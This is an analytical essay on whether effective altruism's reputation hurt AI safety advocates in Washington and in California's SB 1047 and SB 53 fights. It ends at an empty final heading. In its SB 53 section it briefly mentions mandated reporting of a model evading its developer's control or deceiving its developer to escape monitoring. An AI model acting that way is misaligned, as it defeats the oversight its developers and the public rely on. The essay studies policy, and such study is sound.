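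If demand was the main cause, other groups concerned with AI should have gained ground too, and they did. Biden met with civil society advocates, the American Civil Liberties Union met with the White House, and Biden's executive order also covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Of the 127 attendees at Schumer's first seven forums, 13 came from labour unions.

### Scientists and chief executives as messengers

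Another explanation is that people with no stake in effective altruism argued for AI safety. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He and Bengio gave the extinction statement an authority that no EA organisation had, and Akash began citing it in meetings as soon as it appeared. The British government told Parliament that the results of the Bletchley summit included an international report on the science of frontier AI, led by Bengio.

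However, staffers were already agreeing to meetings before the statement came out, so that kind of access did not require famous scientists. The scientists mattered more to senior politicians such as Sunak, who cited hundreds of leading experts. But he also said leaders had a duty to act when so many of "the biggest developers of this technology" were giving warnings, so the chief executives who had visited him in May may have influenced him as much as the scientists did. The executives' warnings were persuasive partly because regulation might cost them money, although critics suspected that they wanted rules that would hinder smaller rivals.

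The scientists also had some ties to the movement. Hinton and Bengio were speaking for themselves, but an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy had asked for their signatures. Byline Times noted that Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, had received a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, though the newspaper's main complaint about Bengio was Mila's funding from Google. A determined critic could link almost anyone in the field to EA, but the link did less damage to people whose reputations rested on something else.

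### Was the damage only delayed?

The gains of 2023 are weak evidence about the effect of the OpenAI crisis, because it came after the commitments, the order and the summit. Apart from its last few weeks, the year is a test only of the effect of FTX's collapse.

Critics were starting to use FTX politically by the autumn. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Byline Times pointed out that Christiano was a director of an organisation that had received $5 million from FTX's fund. Politico's October article described effective altruism to its Washington readers as a movement made famous by the "disgraced" Bankman-Fried. Neither article stopped the summit or the executive order, but policies so close to completion are hard to stop. By January 2024, VentureBeat was reporting concern in Congress about a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

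Officials can react to a scandal within months, so the delay needs explaining. A plausible explanation is that few officials associated AI safety with Bankman-Fried until its advocates became influential enough for reporters to investigate who funded them. If so, the advocates' gains in 2023 helped make the scandal an issue in AI policy.

But FTX was not necessarily the cause of hostility to EA in Washington. Several outsiders whom VentureBeat interviewed that January objected to the movement's ideas, such as its attempts to quantify good deeds or its focus on the end of the world at the expense of present problems. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, denied that EA deserved the credit, saying that officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

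### How growth can hide a loss

In the year after FTX collapsed, governments gave posts and hearings to people with well-documented EA ties. This rules out the strongest version of the damage claim, that the collapse made governments unwilling to work with AI safety advocates. The collapse could still have reduced the advocates' influence by a smaller amount, which the surge of interest in AI would have hidden.

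Comparing AI safety with other AI causes gives a rough test of whether the FTX scandal hurt it. Before FTX collapsed, the Biden administration's best-known document on AI was its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt largely with discrimination, privacy and people's rights when automated systems make decisions about them. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. AI safety seems to have gained ground on civil rights, a cause with no ties to FTX, when reputational damage should have made it lose ground. But ChatGPT probably did more to make people fear powerful AI than to make them worry about biased hiring software. If so, AI safety could have gained even more ground without the scandal, and this comparison would not reveal the harm.

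Licensing was the main thing advocates asked for and did not get, and FTX's collapse may have contributed to that failure, but licensing faced plenty of other obstacles. Akash observed that Congress passes few bills and that the parties each controlled one chamber. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences because they looked "like picking winners", and the AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that they would entrench existing monopolies. None of these reasons involves FTX, though a senator put off by a bill's EA backers would probably not have said so.

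Officials may also have noticed the stigma and accepted it because they needed experts within months and had few alternatives. Nevo told VentureBeat that until recently the EA community had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably dealt with it. As more experts without EA ties entered the field, officials could more easily avoid hiring people who had them, and the scandal could begin to keep people out of jobs they could have gotten in 2023.

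## Did ties to effective altruism cost people jobs and access in Washington?

From October 2023, journalists, legislators and officials repeatedly objected to the role of people with EA ties in American AI policy. In the cases that became public, nearly everyone they objected to kept their post or access. The clear exception is Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the Trump administration chose in April 2026 to run the American AI safety institute and dropped after four days.

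Whether EA's reputation did harm depends on the critics' reasons as well as the results. Someone who objects to an investor in Anthropic paying the salaries of congressional staff would object even if FTX had never failed. Objections to EA itself are better evidence of reputational harm, though they may concern its ideas rather than its scandals.

### The Horizon fellows

In late 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote a series of articles on EA money in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October, described the Horizon Institute's fellowships. Besides the fellows working for Schumer's three allies, Bordelon found one who had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-author of the Senate licensing plan. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for the House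 Science Committee. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people's salaries while they work for the government, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

The main charge was conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Other critics objected to what effective altruists believe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called their fears of catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

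Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Horizon's web page on the fellowship no longer contained that wording. Horizon may have wanted to hide the connection, or it may have become more independent of its founder.

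The offices that hosted fellows mostly defended them. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his office benefited from fellows with a wide range of experience, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson was more guarded, saying that his office's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and worked mainly on biotechnology. No office told Politico it would end a placement.

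Two years later, Horizon was still placing fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in 2025, counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken them. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some. The article focused mostly on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers of such chips priority over foreign ones. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said that its fellows span the ideological spectrum and that their host offices direct their work.

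Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports a total of more than 50 fellows. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to the donors it advises, so it has reason to present the programme as a success, but the Examiner, which had the opposite motive, also described a programme with wide access.

Placements alone are weak evidence that offices did not mind the EA connection, because fellows cost an office nothing and it might accept one it would not have hired. Job offers are better evidence because the government has to pay. The Examiner described two fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Both received offers to continue in government.

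### RAND's role and the NIST grants

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write Biden's executive order on AI. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export limits and a major executive action due within days. In a 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained the reporting duties for AI developers (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

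Cruz meant this as an accusation, but it is also some of the best evidence that people with EA ties had influence a year after FTX collapsed. The drafts are stronger evidence than the six matching recommendations, because the official may have recommended things the White House already planned to do.

Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees questioned the organisation's work on AI, and some feared that it had become a vehicle for EA's ideas. In an interview for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy funded so much AI policy research that think-tank staff who doubted the danger of extinction were reluctant to say so on the record. If that is right, criticising EA was riskier for some careers in late 2023 than having ties to it, which is the opposite of what the damage claim implies.

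The House Science Committee came closer to harming RAND. On 14 December six of its members, including the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about research grants for the new AI Safety Institute. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST had told committee staff in November that it intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. It then failed to mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing.

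The members complained about this secrecy and about the quality of AI safety research, saying that researchers often "fail to provide evidence of their claims". A footnote gave a RAND report on biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review. The letter did not name the intended recipients, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one and that its link to Open Philanthropy worried the committee. One source worked on policy for a major technology company, which may have had its own reasons to oppose RAND's work. That source wondered how RAND could "still" make inroads while taking Open Philanthropy's money, which implies that the money had not yet shut RAND out.

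NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made a decision. RAND may therefore have lost a chance to receive a grant without competing for it. But the members said they were concerned about fairness and scientific quality, and a well-liked think tank could have faced the same complaint.

Congress remained willing to fund the institute itself. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators asked for $10 million in January 2024 to set it up. They included Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds, the three senators whose Horizon fellows Politico had written about three months earlier. In February, Lofgren joined a similar request in the House, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Schumer said in March that NIST would get up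 to $10 million for the institute.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

EA was most clearly the stated objection in Paul Christiano's case. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign because the institute was about to hire Christiano, who had already served on Britain's AI taskforce. They feared that his ties to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the agency had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. The order reportedly came from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

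VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. The report is reasonable evidence that some people objected to Christiano because of EA, but not of how many did.

Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that could threaten national security. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and he had later started one of the main projects for testing other companies' models. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat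 that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required, but that Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would drive away NIST's best scientists.

So an outstanding candidate with a cabinet secretary's support got a senior post despite EA ties. A less distinguished candidate might have fared worse, because a manager who expects staff to resign over one applicant can easily choose another and has no reason to announce why.

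### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the same network three times in 2024. He had every reason to choose the arguments that would embarrass it most, so the ones he chose are some evidence of how useful EA's reputation was to an opponent.

Cruz began in July by asking four agencies about staff paid by outside groups (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). In his letter to Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he described Moskovitz as a leader of the "Effective Altruism" movement who was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. But he concluded that large AI companies were using the fellows to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". In a footnote, he objected to Christiano's former job at OpenAI and did not mention EA.

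In September Cruz wrote to Matheny, mostly to accuse RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media and of favouring established AI companies. He mentioned EA only in passing, when describing Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director who also worked for RAND. Two errors in the letter made RAND look closer to AI companies than it was. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but according to VentureBeat, Matheny had left it at the end of 2023.

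In the third letter, dated 21 November and addressed to Attorney General Merrick Garland, Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The centre was based in Britain, had commented on American policy and spoken at a Senate forum, and was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute that week. Cruz said it seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy". He did not mention EA in the letter, although both Toner and McCauley had been on the centre's board.

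Cruz does not use FTX in his argument in any of the letters. He evidently thought that censorship, foreign interference and the power of large companies would alarm Republicans more. That counts against the idea that FTX was the strongest argument AI safety's opponents had, at least by late 2024. The scandals may have first drawn attention to the network, since Cruz relied heavily on Politico's reporting, but Politico's main complaint was also about money and conflicts of interest.

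There is no public evidence that anyone lost a job because of the letters. Cruz's party was in the minority, so he could ask for documents but not force anyone to hand them over. Letters like these can still reduce access by making officials wary of meeting a group that might have to register as a foreign agent.

### Collin Burns and Anthropic

By June 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. But the Associated Press wrote that the administration hired and fired him within days, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says that the administration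 pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department did not give that reason. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

None of these reports gives EA as the reason. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is an obvious alternative. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the administration had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. The timing fits this quarrel much better than a scandal from 2022 or 2023.

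Anthropic is the AI company most closely associated with EA, so officials who distrusted one may have distrusted the other. But someone in the Commerce Department selected Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, during the dispute, which suggests that his Anthropic connection did not disqualify him in everyone's eyes. To separate the effect of EA ties from that of Anthropic ties, one would need to know how the administration treated a candidate with strong EA ties who had never worked for Anthropic, or a former Anthropic employee with no connection to EA. Burns's removal is at most weak evidence that people lost jobs because of EA's reputation.

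The Washington Examiner's coverage suggests a similar change of target. In 2025 it put effective altruism in its headline about Horizon. Its April 2026 article on the same network, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), did not mention effective altruism. The article, published days before news of Burns's replacement, described how Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. It accused Buchanan of working for policies Anthropic wanted while Moskovitz, the think tank's main backer, had money in the company. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

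Moskovitz seems to have taken that kind of criticism seriously. In 2025 he moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Mitchell 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). In November the centre, which had been renamed again, still had no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Its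 budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

This instability began before Burns and continued without him. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, leaving it without a permanent leader (Fortune, 2025). Fall had the kind of Republican government experience that Burns lacked, but he did not last either. The reputation of Burns's former employer therefore does not fully explain the institute's weakness.

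### One known exclusion and an unknown number of others

| Case | Administration | Main stated ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 and 2025 | Biden, then Trump | Conflict of interest and EA influence | Offices of both parties kept taking fellows |
| NIST research grants, 2023 | Biden | No competition, weak research | NIST considered holding a competition |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | Biden | EA ties | Appointed |
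| Cruz's letters, 2024 | Biden | Company influence, censorship, foreign influence | No known removals |
| Collin Burns, 2026 | Trump | Reportedly ties to Anthropic | Removed |

The only confirmed exclusion took place under a Republican president, but party alone may not explain it, since Republican offices hosted more of Horizon's congressional fellows than Democratic offices. Industry lobbying also surged in 2024, before the change of president, and the dispute with Anthropic came after the change. It is unclear from one removal whether party, lobbying or the dispute mattered.

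These cases contradict the claim that EA ties generally barred people from influential work in Washington. They are weaker evidence on whether the ties made such work harder to get, because they are not a fair sample. Reporters investigate a network when its members have obtained posts, so their articles mostly cover people whom the ties did not stop. If an office drops a candidate after reading her CV, she appears in no article and may never learn the reason. Burns is known only because the department changed its mind so late. If an official had raised his connection to Anthropic a week earlier, people outside the government might never have heard of him.

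Horizon's own records could provide a better test. They might show how many congressional offices interviewed its fellows and how many made offers each year since 2022, and whether the rate fell after the Politico articles. A researcher could compare those figures with those of an older programme, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships, to allow for Congress's growing demand for technical staff. The comparison would still leave out people who didn't apply because they thought a past job at an EA organisation made it pointless.

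## Why did SB 1047 fail and SB 53 succeed in California?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Groups from the same AI safety circles backed both bills, so EA ties alone cannot explain why the results differed. The ties could still have helped to defeat the first bill, or made its backers settle for less in the second.

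### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
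- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer would also need to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power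 to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also award damages. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the regulations defining which models the law covered.

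Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024 by accepting several changes suggested by Anthropic, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. He dropped the plan for a separate new agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

### The coalition and its opponents

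SB 1047 had three official sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation with no roots in EA. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, credits the third group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The post also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers and activists discussed the technology's future. So people worried about AI could still interest an ambitious politician in their cause months after FTX collapsed.

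Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and Anthropic eventually did too. OpenAI, Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed it, as did prominent researchers including Andrew Ng and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li. More than 140 founders of AI start-ups signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

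Critics objected mainly to the bill's content. Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) reported their complaints that its language was vague and that developers might be liable for what customers did with their models. They feared this would deter companies from publishing models for anyone to download and modify. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies, argued that the bill's fundamental mistake was to regulate the development of models instead of their misuse.

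Legislators were not much deterred. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it again by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Other counts differ by one vote.

### How opponents used the sponsors' EA ties

Opponents made the sponsors' connections an issue throughout the summer. When someone posted a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things." The newsletter From the New World complained of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the Center for AI Safety's staff.

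Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the fullest version of the attack in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the technology publication Pirate Wires. He said the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He traced Wiener's links to the movement back to housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more home building, and one of them had sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball also pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might sell services to companies trying to comply with SB 1047.

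Hendrycks gave up his stake in the start-up, which Astral Codex Ten valued at roughly $20 million. This was a measurable cost of the attacks, but it arose from a conflict of interest that would have embarrassed a lobbyist for any cause. Ball portrayed effective altruists as an insular group with odd beliefs, a lot of money and a wish to control AI, without mentioning FTX or the firing of Altman. He could have said much of this even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, though the scandals may have made readers quicker to believe it.

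The number of senators voting against SB 1047 rose from one to nine, but this does not need a special explanation involving EA, such as these attacks. Bills often gain opponents once lobbyists take them seriously, and SB 53 also gained eight between its first and last Senate votes a year later. The Senate first passed it by 37 to 0 and approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

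Opposition from members of Congress probably mattered more than the attacks on social media. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties, and that requiring a shutdown mechanism would scare businesses away from building on other companies' models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and ignored proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then opposed the bill too.

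Lofgren's letters do not mention effective altruism or the bill's sponsors. She had questioned NIST's research grants in 2023, so she probably knew about the EA network, but she had also supported more funding for the US AI Safety Institute. Her scepticism about existential risk resembles that of EA's critics, but she could have held that view regardless of who else believed in the risk. In a second letter, to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said they would support the bill's provisions on CalCompute, whistleblower protection and mandatory public reports. These provisions later formed most of SB 53.

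### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated models by their size and cost, although small, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a risky setting. Finally, he wanted rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

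Newsom's veto message did not mention EA or the sponsors, but officials seldom put such objections in writing, so his comments on the danger itself are more informative. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". A politician trying to distance himself from effective altruists could easily have dismissed their central fear as speculation, as Lofgren had.

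The first two reasons look weak in hindsight because they apply just as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, puts its heaviest duties on large companies, and applies the same rules whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. Astral Codex Ten made a related complaint at the time, that nobody on either side had wanted SB 1047 to cover small models. Newsom's demand for evidence is more credible because he announced an expert group on the day of the veto.

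### What else influenced the governor

Days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said that the outcome of a bill like it "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The public record of who was on those calls is incomplete.

Some of the callers were probably investors. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, identified Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, as a leading opponent of the bill. Conway had given more than $100,000 to defeat the 2021 recall attempt against Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary in favour of the bill, added that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to the governor. A former aide to Wiener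 told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president.

Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that total also covered dozens of other policies, so it is hard to tell how much went toward SB 1047. Newsom also had reasons unrelated to donations to protect the industry. California's budget relies heavily on taxes paid by rich technology workers and investors. In September 2024, he told an audience that signing the wrong bills could have "a profound impact on our competitive strength".

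Pelosi may have opposed SB 1047 for a reason unrelated to EA. White and Korte reported that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to run against her daughter to succeed her in Congress.

The bill's backers also blamed the industry. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety said supporters had faced an industry unaccustomed to substantial regulation. Astral Codex Ten attributed the investors' victory to the political influence they had been building for decades. Advocates may prefer to blame billionaires rather than their own reputation, but the blog was addressed largely to sympathetic readers and drew on anonymous sources inside the campaign, so it would have been a natural place to complain that the EA label had hurt them in Sacramento.

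Other technology bills provide a better check on the role of ties to effective altruism (EA). In both 2023 and 2024, Newsom vetoed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. In 2024 he also helped arrange a deal that replaced a bill requiring Google and Meta to pay for news. Neither effort was connected to EA, and in both cases Newsom wanted to protect the technology industry. A bill like SB 1047 could therefore fail without EA ties.

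However, industry opposition did not always succeed. In 2024 Newsom signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, although trade associations representing Meta and Google opposed it. He also signed more than a dozen AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. It seems more likely that SB 1047 failed because it threatened the development of the industry's most valuable new product than because its sponsors had a worse reputation than those of the other bills. Protecting children from social media, by contrast, was popular and familiar.

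The OpenAI board crisis may have contributed indirectly to SB 1047's failure. If MacAskill is right that Altman's firing turned parts of the technology industry against EA, some investors may have fought the bill harder because they saw it as another attempt by the same people to take control of AI. In that case, the scandal would have reduced AI safety's influence on Newsom through his donors, even if they never mentioned effective altruism to him. But OpenAI, Meta and Google had strong commercial reasons to oppose the bill anyway, and the public record does not show how much resentment added to the opposition.

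### The governor's experts

Newsom's working group did not look like a victory for advocates when he announced it, because one of its leaders, Li, had argued publicly against SB 1047 and had her own AI start-up. Olle doubted that anything meaningful would result and called it ironic to entrust safety rules to people who had opposed them. The other leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

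The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not endorse any bill. It built its recommendations around "trust but verify", under which companies should disclose their models' risks and what they do about them, report serious incidents and let employees raise concerns safely. Deborah Raji, a critic of licensing in 2023, was among the contributors.

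The report also took the advocates' concerns seriously. Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025) highlighted the report's warning that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without safeguards, and its finding that AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown. The report listed loss of control among the risks for which there was "unclear but growing evidence". Effective altruists had been giving that warning for years, but this time it came from a group chosen by the governor and led in part by one of SB 1047's best-known critics.

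Advocates can claim some indirect credit for this. Newsom created the group because he had just vetoed their bill and wanted to show he took the problem seriously. After the veto, Wiener said SB 1047 would have been a long-term win if its failure led to real policy. A count of laws passed in 2024 would miss that the defeated bill had put the subject on the governor's agenda.

### What SB 53 requires

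SB 53 started as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and Wiener expanded it after the experts had reported. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

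SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. These provisions address scenarios that critics of EA had called science fiction. If the movement's ideas had become an embarrassment in Sacramento, the sponsors would have had good reason to leave these provisions out.

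Under SB 53, however, each company chooses its own safety measures. The state can punish a company for breaking its published promises, but it cannot block a model's release on the grounds that those promises were too weak. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's strictest requirements.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
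| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training; redacted copy published | Published framework that the company must follow |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | No general ban |
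| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing costs, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
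| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because a company can violate it just by failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. But SB 1047 would have let the state punish companies for failing to take reasonable care, while SB 53 mostly punishes them for failing to disclose information, making false statements or breaking their own commitments.

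The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's supporters, including the state Democratic Party, the state labour federation, the University of California and several groups whose names show their interest in extinction, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It lists trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, as opponents, but names no leading AI company on either side. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to let companies satisfy state rules by meeting federal or European commitments. The final law allows something similar for incident reports, if the state designates an equivalent federal rule.

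The Office of the Governor of California credited the working group in its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and blamed the federal government for failing to produce a sensible AI policy. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said in a joint statement that the law moved California towards the principles in their report.

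### Why the second bill succeeded

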